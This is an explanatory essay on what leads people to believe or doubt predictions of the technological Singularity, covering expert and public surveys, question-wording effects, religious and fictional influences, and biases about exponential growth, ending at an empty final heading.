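# What makes people believe or doubt predictions of the Singularity and other transformative technology

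## What is predicted and how belief in it is measured

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and improve themselves, so that change outpaces people's ability to foresee it. It is the most extreme of the forecasts about transformative technology, meaning technology that would change society about as much as agriculture or industry did. Other such forecasts concern human-level AI and mind uploading, which is the copying of a person's mind into a computer. People have argued over these ideas since at least the 1960s, and the same evidence leads some to think that only the date is uncertain and others to dismiss the ideas as fantasy.

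As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They also do a growing share of the research used to develop their successors, but they cannot yet do every job that people do.

### Three claims under one name

The statistician I. J. Good set out the core argument in the 1960s. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

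The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made "the Singularity" the usual name for the idea. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) allowed for several routes to superhuman intelligence, including computer networks, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge based his forecast mostly on the steady growth of computing power, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave fixed years because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results "in thirty years" for thirty years.

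In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, but he called this only a precursor to the Singularity. He expected machines to then redesign themselves in faster and faster cycles until unenhanced people could no longer follow, a point he dated to 2045.

So there are three claims here, and a person can accept one without the others:

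- Machines will reach human level across the board.
- Once they do, they will improve themselves rapidly.
- This will happen by a particular date.

The dates refer to different events. Vinge's 2030 is the latest he expected superhuman intelligence to arrive, while Kurzweil's 2045 marks a stage well after machines match people. AI Impacts, a research group that also surveys AI researchers, finds it unclear in its commentary *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* what event the 2045 date marks. Kurzweil tied it to machines a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence, but AI Impacts saw no reason why the much earlier machines of the 2030s would not already have transformed society. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was also vague when he declared in July 2026 that the world was now in the Singularity but that there was no single decisive tipping point. Whether he was right depends largely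 on which of the three claims one has in mind.

When asked about the claims separately, AI researchers tend to believe that superhuman machines will come but have considerable doubt about a sudden leap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and, within five years, makes technological progress more than ten times faster. The median researcher gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. In answer to another question, the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that machines vastly better than people at every profession would exist two years after machines reached human level, and a 60 per cent chance that they would exist after thirty years.

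*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a "slow takeoff" as continuous progress that outsiders can observe, and a "fast takeoff" as a jump that outpaces them. Even in a slow takeoff, growth may be faster than exponential.

Someone who calls the Singularity unlikely may still agree with an enthusiast about most of the steps towards it, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. Suppose someone sees an 80 per cent chance of human-level machines this century and, if they arrive, a 50 per cent chance of rapid self-improvement. That person should give the combination a 40 per cent chance, and a lower one if the prediction also sets a deadline.

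### Credence, and four different answers

A person's *credence* in a claim is how probable they think it is, from 0 to 100 per cent. A *prior* is the credence someone holds before considering a given piece of evidence. Two people with very different priors can read the same news about AI, both find a prediction more probable, and still disagree widely. *Calibration* is how closely a person's credences match results over many claims. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many claims a credence of 70 per cent, about 70 per cent of them turn out to be true. A single event provides little evidence of calibration, which is a problem when the predicted event can happen only once.

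Surveys often aim at credence and catch something else. At least four answers get mixed together:

- **Can I imagine it?** A person may picture a thinking machine vividly and still give it a low credence, or fail to picture one and wrongly treat that as evidence against it.
- **Do I want it?** Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the statement that human survival depends on building such a machine early. That is a reason to want the machine. It has no direct bearing on whether anyone will manage to build it.
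- **Will it happen?** This is the question about credence proper.
- **When?** A date means little without the answer to the question before it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports separately how likely experts think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is and when they expect it if it comes. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Its spring 2026 survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that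 AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. Someone who held exactly those two views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40 per cent, half of 80, which is lower than the shorthand "experts expect AGI by 2050" suggests.

Answers to yes-or-no questions can also be mistaken for probabilities. If 30 per cent of people say that something will happen, that doesn't mean the public gives it a 30 per cent chance. If everyone put the chance at 45 per cent, nobody answering honestly would say yes.

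### An odd result from Sweden

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey that put yes-or-no questions of this kind to a random sample of Swedish adults between June and October 2024. Of the 4,046 people invited, 1,026 answered, about a quarter, so people interested in AI may be over-represented. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six developments, and those who said yes then chose a time range. The survey measures belief more cleanly than many because it asked "whether" and "when" separately and did not mix either with what respondents wanted.

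Most respondents (82.6 per cent) expected major medical advances. Only 28.4 per cent expected computers or robots that could perform all types of jobs as well as humans. Yet 33.9 per cent expected superintelligent machines that humans could not control.

The last pair looks incoherent. A machine far more intelligent than people, and powerful enough to escape their control, should be able to do every job, so no one should rate superintelligence as the more likely of the two. Yet at least 5.5 per cent of respondents, and possibly many more, must have said yes to superintelligence and no to machines that can do every job.

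The wording of the questions can explain some of this. The jobs question includes robots and covers *all* types of job, so a respondent who doubts that a machine will ever be a good midwife or priest can answer no and still fear a superintelligence that runs on servers and has no body. The question also didn't exclude jobs that are valued partly because a human does them. The superintelligence question doesn't mention work at all.

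The time ranges fit this reading. About 20 per cent of all respondents expected machines that could do all jobs to arrive within fifteen years, and 17 per cent expected uncontrollable superintelligence by then, which is the logical order. Within twenty years, the two were level at about 23 per cent. Almost all of the reversal comes from people who placed superintelligence more than twenty years away. That range was chosen by 10.8 per cent for superintelligence and 5.4 per cent for the all-jobs machine. Perhaps some people chose "more than 20 years" because they could imagine superintelligence, not because they had much confidence it would happen. The figures can't settle that, but they suggest that people's answers are inconsistent mainly about the far future, where they have least to go on.

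### Experts move with the wording too

It would be easy to put all this down to an uninformed public. The surveys of AI researchers make that hard. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, which they called "high-level machine intelligence". They asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*, or "full automation of labor". Both versions told people to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, and to think about what would be feasible rather than what employers would adopt. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should lie close together. In three rounds of the survey they were never less than sixty years apart:

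| Survey | Every task, 50% chance by | Every occupation, 50% chance by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

These dates are now old, but the gap between them is still informative. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused it. Only the task version included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In the occupation version, people first had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Even a few minutes spent thinking about the hardest case might make people more cautious. Fors Connolly and colleagues recognised that their own question about jobs resembles the occupation version and may have pushed Swedes towards doubt in the same way.

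A smaller change in the question also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues gave half the researchers a probability and asked for the year, and gave the other half a year and asked for the probability. In the 2023 survey, the estimated time until high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of existing was 17 years with the first method and 34 with the second. The respondents were assigned to the two groups at random, so differences in their knowledge of AI are unlikely to explain the gap.

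In late 2025 there was a public dispute about what a forecast's number refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute had given its expert panel three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, describing slow, moderate and rapid progress. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three scenarios and summarises them. In the slow one, AI can handle half of all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 per cent chance and the slow one 28 per cent.

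Critics complained that respondents had no option below "slow", and that calling so much progress slow would push every answer upwards. The institute replied that respondents were asked only for the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, but it agreed that its report should have mentioned this. A lower option was possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the lowest is "Progress stalls", in which capabilities remain largely unchanged after 2025. One critic put the odds of even the slow scenario at well under one in a thousand. The AI systems of 2026 already make that estimate look far too low for software, but the complaint about the options doesn't depend on it.

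The more damaging objection was that the institute had asked experts what *percentage of panellists* would choose each scenario in 2030, then reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. The two can differ widely. An expert might give rapid progress a 23 per cent chance, and expect 90 per cent of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happened and 20 per cent to choose it if it didn't. The expected share is then 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 per cent. Reporting that answer as a probability would overstate the expert's credence by more than half.

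The institute had a decent reason for asking this way, because it can score a forecast about what a panel will say, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". It corrected the description in its report, but the data remain doubtful because at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to answering the simpler question by mistake, and others probably did too.

Karger and colleagues, who ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026, asked for the probability that each scenario would be the best match, again as judged by an imagined expert panel. Economists gave 38.6 per cent to slow progress, 47.4 to moderate and 14.0 to rapid. The figure for rapid progress is well below the earlier panel's 23 per cent, but the respondents were different, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the new wording.

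## The view that belief comes from hope and storytelling

Some scholars think that people believe in the Singularity mainly for reasons that have little to do with evidence. In their view, the idea expresses the old hope of escaping death in technical language, and science fiction has made it familiar enough to seem likely. A modest version of this view is only that hope and stories helped the idea spread, while a stronger version is that few people would find it credible without them.

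### The parallel with religious apocalypse

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compares popular books about robots and AI with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. His main examples are the books of Kurzweil and of Hans Moravec, a roboticist who argued in the 1980s that people would upload their minds into machines. Geraci finds that such authors mostly reject God but keep the plot:

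| Part of the story | Ancient apocalypse | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A corrupt present | Evil makes good people suffer, and sin taints everyone | Biological minds learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| An imminent break | God will soon defeat evil | Machines will soon surpass human intelligence |
| New bodies | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies | People upload their minds into machines |
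| A new world | The saved live for ever in God's kingdom | Uploaded minds live for ever in cyberspace |
| Why it must happen | God has planned it | Technological evolution makes it inevitable |

Even the order of events is similar. Geraci and Robinson (2019) point out in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that in Christian tradition Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the final destruction, while in the AI version technology creates an earthly paradise before machines replace biological life.

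Geraci's comparison with Japan bears more directly on causes than a resemblance does, since a resemblance could be a coincidence. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential to become a Buddha. Geraci thinks these traditions help explain why Japanese people welcome robots into public life, and that they offer an alternative to the Western story of uploading. If people in different religious cultures have different hopes for the same machines, the machines alone can't explain those hopes. But Japan and the West differ in many other ways. Geraci also did not measure how probable people in either place thought the Singularity was, so his comparison is better evidence of which futures people hope for than of how likely they think those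 futures are.

Likeness to religion is also not evidence that a prediction is false. People told stories about human flight for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. Geraci doesn't claim otherwise, and wants the public to notice the religious content of these books whether or not their forecasts are accurate. Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, holds that the Singularity is not itself a religion but is compatible with religious views. The likeness is strong for predictions of uploading and immortality, but weak for the claim that machines will reach human-level intelligence. It is also weak for Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which doesn't depend on new bodies or resurrection.

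The other difficulty is that many believers expect a catastrophe. Vinge listed the physical extinction of humanity among the possible outcomes, and a third of Swedish respondents expected a superintelligence that humans could not control. These beliefs hardly seem comforting. Geraci and Robinson can account for them, because an apocalypse may destroy people as well as save them, and they cite the researcher Beth Singler's argument that anxiety lies behind both the hope and the dread. That may well be right, but it makes the explanation harder to test, because almost any believer will fit it if both hope and fear produce belief.

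### The charge of fideism

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) go further in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* and argue that belief in the Singularity is faith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism* defines fideism as the view that faith is independent of reason or even opposed to it. The Bringsjords published a fuller version of their paper, written with Paul Bello, in *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), a collection of essays with replies.

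The argument begins with events that are weighty, unseen and distant in time. An event is weighty if rational people who knew it was coming would greatly change their beliefs and behaviour. The resurrection of Jesus is one of the model cases, and the arrival within a century of machines vastly more intelligent than people also qualifies. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello allow three possible bases for believing in such an event:

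- **Rationalism:** the believer has a logically valid argument, and each of its premises is at least probable.
- **Empiricism:** the believer has directly perceived the thing in question, perhaps with a valid argument to extend what perception shows.
- **Fideism:** the believer has little or no evidence, and every argument available has at least one premise that is no better than a toss-up.

Anyone whose belief fails the first two standards is therefore a fideist. The argument they put to the test is Good's, in the form that the philosopher David Chalmers gave it in 2010:

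1. People will create human-level AI.
2. If there is human-level AI, it will create AI above the human level.
3. If there is AI above the human level, it will create superintelligence.
4. So there will be superintelligence.

Bringsjord and his co-authors accept the argument's logic but dispute its premises, mainly the first. They begin with the possibility that human minds can do things that no ordinary computer can. Mathematicians have described imaginary machines more powerful than a Turing machine, the standard idealised model of a computer. If brains work like those machines and AI does not, AI will never reach human level. They argue that because nobody has ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt, premise 1 is not beyond reasonable doubt either.

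They then observe that in 2012 a sharp toddler was still far better at conversation than any machine. They add that no machine could take a mathematical definition of an arbitrary function on whole numbers and write a program to compute it, even for functions taught in a first programming class.

That left the weaker claim that the premises are probable. They thought the long history of failure made human-level AI look unlikely, but conceded that this "isn't much of an argument". So they also argued that people who expect machines to be more intelligent than humans should be able to explain what the extra intelligence consists of, other than greater speed. They had searched believers' writings and found no explanation. They concluded that believers are fideists, but added that the Singularity might happen anyway.

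The part about observation is out of date. In 2011 the Bringsjords counted directly perceived facts about what AI could do as evidence against the Singularity. As of 2026, AI systems converse fluently and write working programs from descriptions much looser than a mathematical definition. By the same standard, these facts support premise 1, and the growing share of AI research done by AI systems is some evidence for premise 2.

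In his published reply, the futurist Michael Anissimov saw no basis for the idea that brains outdo Turing machines. He suspected that people believe it because they want humans to be special, which would make it wishful thinking on the sceptics' side. Vinge, who also replied, thought the standard of proof was wrong. He argued that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for future technology can usually do no better than set out several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He also gave the missing account of superhuman intelligence. He agreed that running the software of 2012 very fast would achieve nothing, but argued that a machine that could pass for human in conversation and ran much faster than a brain would be superhuman in at least a weak sense.

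The label is also questionable because a fideist, in the ordinary sense, thinks that faith can do without reasons, whereas Good and Chalmers gave reasons. If one of their premises is weak, they have argued badly, but that doesn't make them fideists. A commenter on the forum LessWrong similarly complained that someone who sets out to debunk the arguments for a belief has admitted that there are some.

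More seriously, the framework treats belief as all or nothing. Suppose premise 1 has a 60 per cent chance of being true, and each later step has a 60 per cent chance if the one before it comes about. Every premise then counts as probable, so a rationalist of the weakest kind may believe the conclusion. Yet the conclusion's probability is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. The framework also offers no grounds for criticising a person who gives the Singularity a 22 per cent chance and thinks this is high enough to prepare for.

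### Immortality as software

In her chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot criticises a narrower claim, the promise that people will live for ever as software. She calls this "techno-supernaturalism". It replaces the soul with a program, God with a superintelligence, and resurrection with a simulation of the dead person.

Kurzweil argues that a person is a pattern of information and so survives if a computer preserves the pattern. But a computer could run two copies. If having the pattern makes each copy the original person, then the copies must also be the same person as each other, even though there are two of them. Kurzweil admits that a copy made during his lifetime would not be him, but says he still holds the theory. Proudfoot takes this as believing something he can see is false, which is close to Voltaire's description of faith.

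This seems a little harsh, since philosophers often keep a theory with an unsolved puzzle while they look for a repair. Proudfoot herself examines one repair, which treats being the same person as a matter of degree, and finds that it leads to further paradoxes. Her stronger point is that even if all Kurzweil's forecasts about computers and brain scanning came true, they would not show that an upload is the same person as the original.

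Proudfoot uses terror management theory to explain why people want to believe. This psychological theory holds that the drive to survive and the knowledge of death together produce terror, which people relieve by believing in some kind of immortality. In his reply, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen found this explanation plausible but perhaps unnecessary, because belief in an afterlife is so common that even a firm atheist will have absorbed it.

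Neither of them measured whether people who fear death more are more likely to expect uploading. Proudfoot also accepts that the psychological explanation does not make the Singularity hypothesis false. Someone could agree with her whole argument about uploading and still expect superhuman machines by 2040.

### Dates that fall within a lifetime

If the fear of death shapes forecasts, people should tend to predict life-saving technology within their own lifetimes. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed people who had publicly predicted mind uploading and compared the predicted dates with the years the predictors would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case, so each person expected uploading to arrive in time to save them. The writer Kevin Kelly later named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel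 Garreau. According to this law, favourable predictions about future technology tend to fall just inside the predictor's lifetime.

If this were true, we could learn the predictor's age from a predicted date, but very little about the technology. Two forecasters, aged 30 and 60, who look at the same evidence in the same year should on average expect the same wait if only the evidence matters. If both instead expect uploading at their seventieth birthday, the younger one will predict a wait of 40 years and the older one 10.

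Maes's list is too small and informal to establish that wishful thinking shapes the predictions. If most of the people on it were about forty, and all of them gave the traditional "thirty years", their dates would fall late in their expected lifetimes even without wishful thinking. People who expect uploading long after their deaths also have less reason to announce it. It is also unclear how long a "lifetime" should be when the predictor hopes to extend it. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the Singularity. Researchers have since tested the Maes-Garreau law on a larger set of dated predictions.

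### Science fiction as the carrier

Hope might explain why people welcome the idea, but many first encounter it in fiction. Moravec first published on mind uploading in 1978 in *Analog*, a science-fiction magazine. Vinge's 1993 paper cites a story by Greg Bear to illustrate how fast the change might be. Geraci visited Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, and found that quite a few robotics students knew of these ideas from science fiction. In *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, the novelist Cory Doctorow could not decide whether the Singularity was a technical belief system or a spiritual one.

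Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* suggests that fiction may mislead readers into thinking that intelligence appears by itself once computers are powerful enough. Stories about superintelligence show what the machine does but almost never how someone builds it. In *The Terminator*, the military computer network simply "got smart". In Vinge's novella *True Names*, the villain grows unnoticed from a leftover piece of government security software. The article calls the Singularity "a secular, SF-based belief system".

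In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and researcher Dejan Grba makes a broader argument that science fiction inspires engineers but also makes certain ideas seem settled whatever their merits, at the expense of alternatives. He adds money as a cause separate from hope. Companies gain from grand, vague promises, and in his view they also gain from warnings, because a company that warns of dangerous AI can present itself as one of the few responsible enough to build it. This explains predictions of disaster better than wishful thinking does, but it is less good at explaining why people with nothing to sell believe them. Grba offers no data on what persuades people.

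The idea of the Singularity originated outside fiction. Vinge traced it to two mathematicians, Good and John von Neumann, who spoke in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, although von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technological progress. But science and fiction influenced each other, since Good advised his readers to take science fiction seriously.

Writing science fiction does not make a person a believer either. Ramez Naam, whose novels feature uploaded minds, is the main critic Popular Science quotes. He argued that AI was producing only better specialised systems and was not moving towards general ones. That argument has held up poorly, because a single system can now hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems.

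### What the view predicts

The case so far rests on resemblances, anecdotes and guesses about motive. But if hope and storytelling really do raise credence, they should leave traces that researchers can look for:

- **Fiction:** People who read or watch more science fiction about AI should find the Singularity more probable. That alone would prove little, because people who already find thinking machines plausible may choose such stories. The sharper prediction is that people whom an experimenter assigns at random to a story will raise their credence afterwards.
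- **Wishes:** Among people who know equally much about AI, those who want a technology should expect it more, and sooner, than those who dread it. People with a strong fear of death should give uploading an especially high credence. If the fearful and the hopeful turn out to expect the same thing, hope is not what drives the belief.
- **Age:** Among forecasts made in the same year, older people should predict shorter waits, by about one year for each extra year of age if the Maes–Garreau claim is right in its strict form. The effect should be strongest for technologies that might save the forecaster's life and weak or absent for the ones that might end it.

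## The view that disbelief comes from unfamiliarity and habit

Habit might make people doubt a prediction without good evidence, just as hope and stories might make them believe one. On this view, most sceptics reject the Singularity because it sounds strange, resembles a film, or depends on a kind of growth they rarely see in daily life, not because they have studied the case for it and found a flaw.

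### Strangeness as a sign of falsity

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about superintelligent machines since the 1990s, described people's habit of thinking a claim is less probable the more it clashes with what they consider typical. He suggested that this *absurdity heuristic* is the mirror image of what psychologists call the representativeness heuristic. People using that shortcut judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles what they know. The absurdity heuristic would lead people to doubt both an egg that unscrambles itself and a machine that thinks.

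The alarm is usually right, since eggs don't unscramble. *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, an essay about when it is a mistake to dismiss something as absurd, quotes Yudkowsky's list of three situations in which the heuristic misleads:

- A person knows the underlying laws. Most objects fall, but anyone who can calculate the lift of a helium balloon should trust the calculation.
- A person has abstract evidence, such as statistics, that ought to outweigh a first impression.
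- The look of the world is itself changing. Over fifty years, "normal" changes so much that a prediction's unlikeness to the present says little against it.

The third applies most directly to technology. In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest faced an accusation of fraud for selling shares in a radio telephone company. His accusers called it absurd to claim that the human voice would cross the Atlantic "before many years". Engineers managed it in 1915. Yudkowsky thought it better to ask whether a prediction breaks a known physical law. Much of the twentieth century would have looked absurd in the nineteenth, he wrote, but none of it violated the conservation of energy. (A reader pointed out that nuclear reactions did violate the law as physicists understood it in 1850.)

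He also made a bolder claim, that calling future developments absurd had worked worse than saying "I don't know". Readers objected that he was thinking of the strange things that had happened and forgetting the many that had not. Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose "absurd" means a credence of 1 per cent and "I don't know" means 50 per cent. One standard way to score forecasters is to multiply together the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. If one of ten strange predictions comes true, the scores are:

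- 1 per cent for each: 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.009
- 50 per cent for each: 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001
- 10 per cent for each: 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.039

The scoffer does about nine times better than the person who shrugs, but four times worse than someone who gave the right odds. Scoffing is worse than shrugging only if more than about 15 per cent of strange predictions come true. Yudkowsky gave no count of how many do.

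Some of the best-known predictions of the Singularity have missed their dates. *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010) lists Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast of a Singularity by 2021, which Yudkowsky had already disowned.

Strangeness may count less against an idea when an expert proposes it. In *Crazy New Ideas* (2021), the investor Paul Graham accepts that most implausible-sounding ideas are bad, but makes an exception for those proposed by reasonable people who are experts in the field. They know how the idea sounds, so if they propose it anyway, they probably know something that others don't. Good arguably met that standard in 1965, so his argument deserved a careful reading, even though the date he predicted turned out to be wrong.

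### Future shock levels

How strange a prediction seems also depends on the listener. In 1999 Yudkowsky published a scale of *future shock levels*, which ranks people by the strangest technology they can consider calmly. It runs from level 0, for people at ease with everyday technology, to level 4, for people at ease with the Singularity. Human-level AI and uploading are at level 3. The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* suggests that you have probably found your level if the lower ones seem boring and the higher ones look flaky. One person could therefore find a forecast boring and another find it flaky, even if they had seen the same evidence.

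But the scale measures comfort with an idea, not credence in it. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, a message to a mailing list, explained that it was about what people could take in their stride, and complained that most users applied it to what fascinated them. He joked that New Age believers belonged at about minus three because pyramids still impressed them. A commenter on *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, who had once believed in the Singularity, was still comfortable discussing any scenario, however wild, without expecting it to happen. Familiarity may stop a person from rejecting a prediction reflexively and still leave them giving it a 5 per cent chance.

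The scale is also flattering to the people at the top of it. The same commenter noted that the people who consider the higher levels more correct are already at those levels. The Foresight Institute did not endorse any level as correct, but it did recommend using careful wording to move people up. If wording alone can move them, feeling comfortable with an idea is no better evidence of whether it is true than feeling shocked by it.

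### Neglected by academics, confused with films

Chalmers gave a similar explanation for why academics had paid the idea little attention. Good was an eminent academic, yet his 1965 article attracted little interest, and later discussion took place mainly in internet forums, popular books and workshops run by the Singularity Institute, an independent organisation. Chalmers thought that perhaps the idea's "highly speculative flavor" had put academics off, and he considered this a shame. He offered no evidence for the explanation. He had been thinking about the idea since the early 1990s, but this long familiarity had not made him expect it soon. In 2010 he said that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, although he gave it better than even odds by 2100.

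The 26 commentaries on his article provide a small test. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers sorted them by attitude and counted about seven wholehearted sceptics. By his account, three dealt with his arguments in detail and four did not really engage with them. That fits the idea that many sceptics reject the Singularity without examining the case for it. However, Chalmers was judging replies to his own paper, and he did not report how well its supporters engaged with the arguments. Two of the four wholehearted supporters wrote mainly about other matters.

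The four sceptics also gave reasons for their doubts. One of them, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, argued that AI was still far from human level, and that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds to design a better one. Chalmers answered that machine learning might take a quite different route, and AI's progress since then has supported his view.

Academics may also neglect an idea without disbelieving it. Two commentators thought other problems, such as environmental catastrophe and dependence on the internet, deserved more attention. Chalmers replied that even a 1 per cent chance of a Singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it.

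The neglect did not last. In March 2013 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, one of the supporters in Chalmers's count, praised the collection edited by Eden and colleagues, writing that the Singularity had "finally" become an acceptable subject. Machines could not yet hold a fluent conversation, so that ability cannot explain the change.

Amnon Eden, the first editor of that collection, argues in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that critics often attack the plots of films instead of the hypotheses. In *The Terminator*, a malevolent machine sends robots to kill people. According to Eden, nearly all serious writers on the Singularity reject that scenario and worry instead that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people. Humans hunted the sea mink to extinction without intending to, and a superintelligence might treat us with the same lack of concern. Showing that machines have no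 reason to hate us doesn't address that worry.

Fiction is therefore a cause of belief in one explanation and of doubt in the other. Both effects could be real, in different people, and interviewers have found that an idea can seem less credible when it resembles a film. But Eden's claim that critics "often" blamed serious authors for film plots has thin support, since his examples are two press articles. He also discusses the physicist Eric Chaisson, whose objection has nothing to do with films. Chaisson accepts that superintelligence may come, but argues that on a cosmic scale it would matter no more than earlier leaps in complexity. Eden admits, too, that believers had made themselves hard to criticise by disagreeing about the causes, the timing and even whether the superintelligence would be a machine or an enhanced human.

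### Exponential growth bias

Many forecasts of the Singularity rest on what Eden and colleagues call the argument from acceleration. According to this argument, technological progress has long been speeding up and will probably keep doing so for several decades, and if it does, the results will transform society. Anyone who underestimates accelerating growth will find this conclusion too extreme to believe.

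*Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to treat exponential growth as if it followed a straight line. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. It gains 1 in the first year, so someone who expects the same gain every year will forecast 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 after ten years. The true figure is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The error is easy to miss in the early years because it is still small. After two years, the straight-line forecast is 3 and the true figure is 4.

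In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) measured the bias in March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19. Nearly all of their 227 participants were students at Swiss universities in subjects other than science and mathematics. The participants had to imagine a country with 974 cases of a disease and guess, without a calculator, how many cases there would be after 30 days. One group saw the growth rate as a daily percentage, and the other saw the same rate as a doubling time.

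| Growth of the disease | Correct answer | Median guess | Guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubles every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |

At 26 per cent growth a day, a straight line gives about 8,600 cases, and the median guess was far closer to that than to the true figure. The disease would pass 15,000 cases after about 12 days. More than four in five students in each group thought most of the others had guessed too low, so knowing about the bias did not protect them from it. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* reports that advanced training in mathematics doesn't reliably protect people either.

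People underestimate exponential growth less when it is presented better. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found that Americans underestimated the growth in coronavirus cases over five days by 45.7 per cent, and that a three-sentence warning reduced the bias. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that people underestimated most when they saw the data on an ordinary graph. Some predictions were near the target when the graph had a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Kurzweil uses logarithmic graphs to show the growth of computing power.

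None of these experiments was about AI, so they show that the bias exists but not that it causes doubt about the Singularity. Schonger and Sele also told their students how fast the disease would grow for the whole month, whereas much of the disagreement about AI is over whether the growth will continue.

### Trends that level off

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that explosive growth probably won't continue for long enough to produce a singularity. Many quantities grow explosively for a time and then level off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

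A levelling-off is hard to see in advance. If the quantity in the earlier example follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped path, with a ceiling of 100, its values after the first three years are about 2.0, 3.9 and 7.5, barely different from 2, 4 and 8. After ten years it is 91. The straight-line forecast of 11 is too low by a factor of eight, but the exponential forecast of 1,024 is too high by a factor of eleven. Someone who has learned not to extrapolate in a straight line can therefore make just as large an error by overestimating.

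One reason Thorstad gives to expect a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but only by adding money and people as their research productivity fell eighteen-fold. He also points to bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit but the remaining tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

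Thorstad argues that the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them, so the first of these reasons still applies even though AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. That may be right about the long run, but it doesn't show how far AI can go before the slowdown begins.

He is an awkward example for the view that doubt comes from unfamiliarity, because he knows the literature, understands exponential growth and accepts that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts the intelligence explosion that is supposed to follow.

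### How to test the explanation

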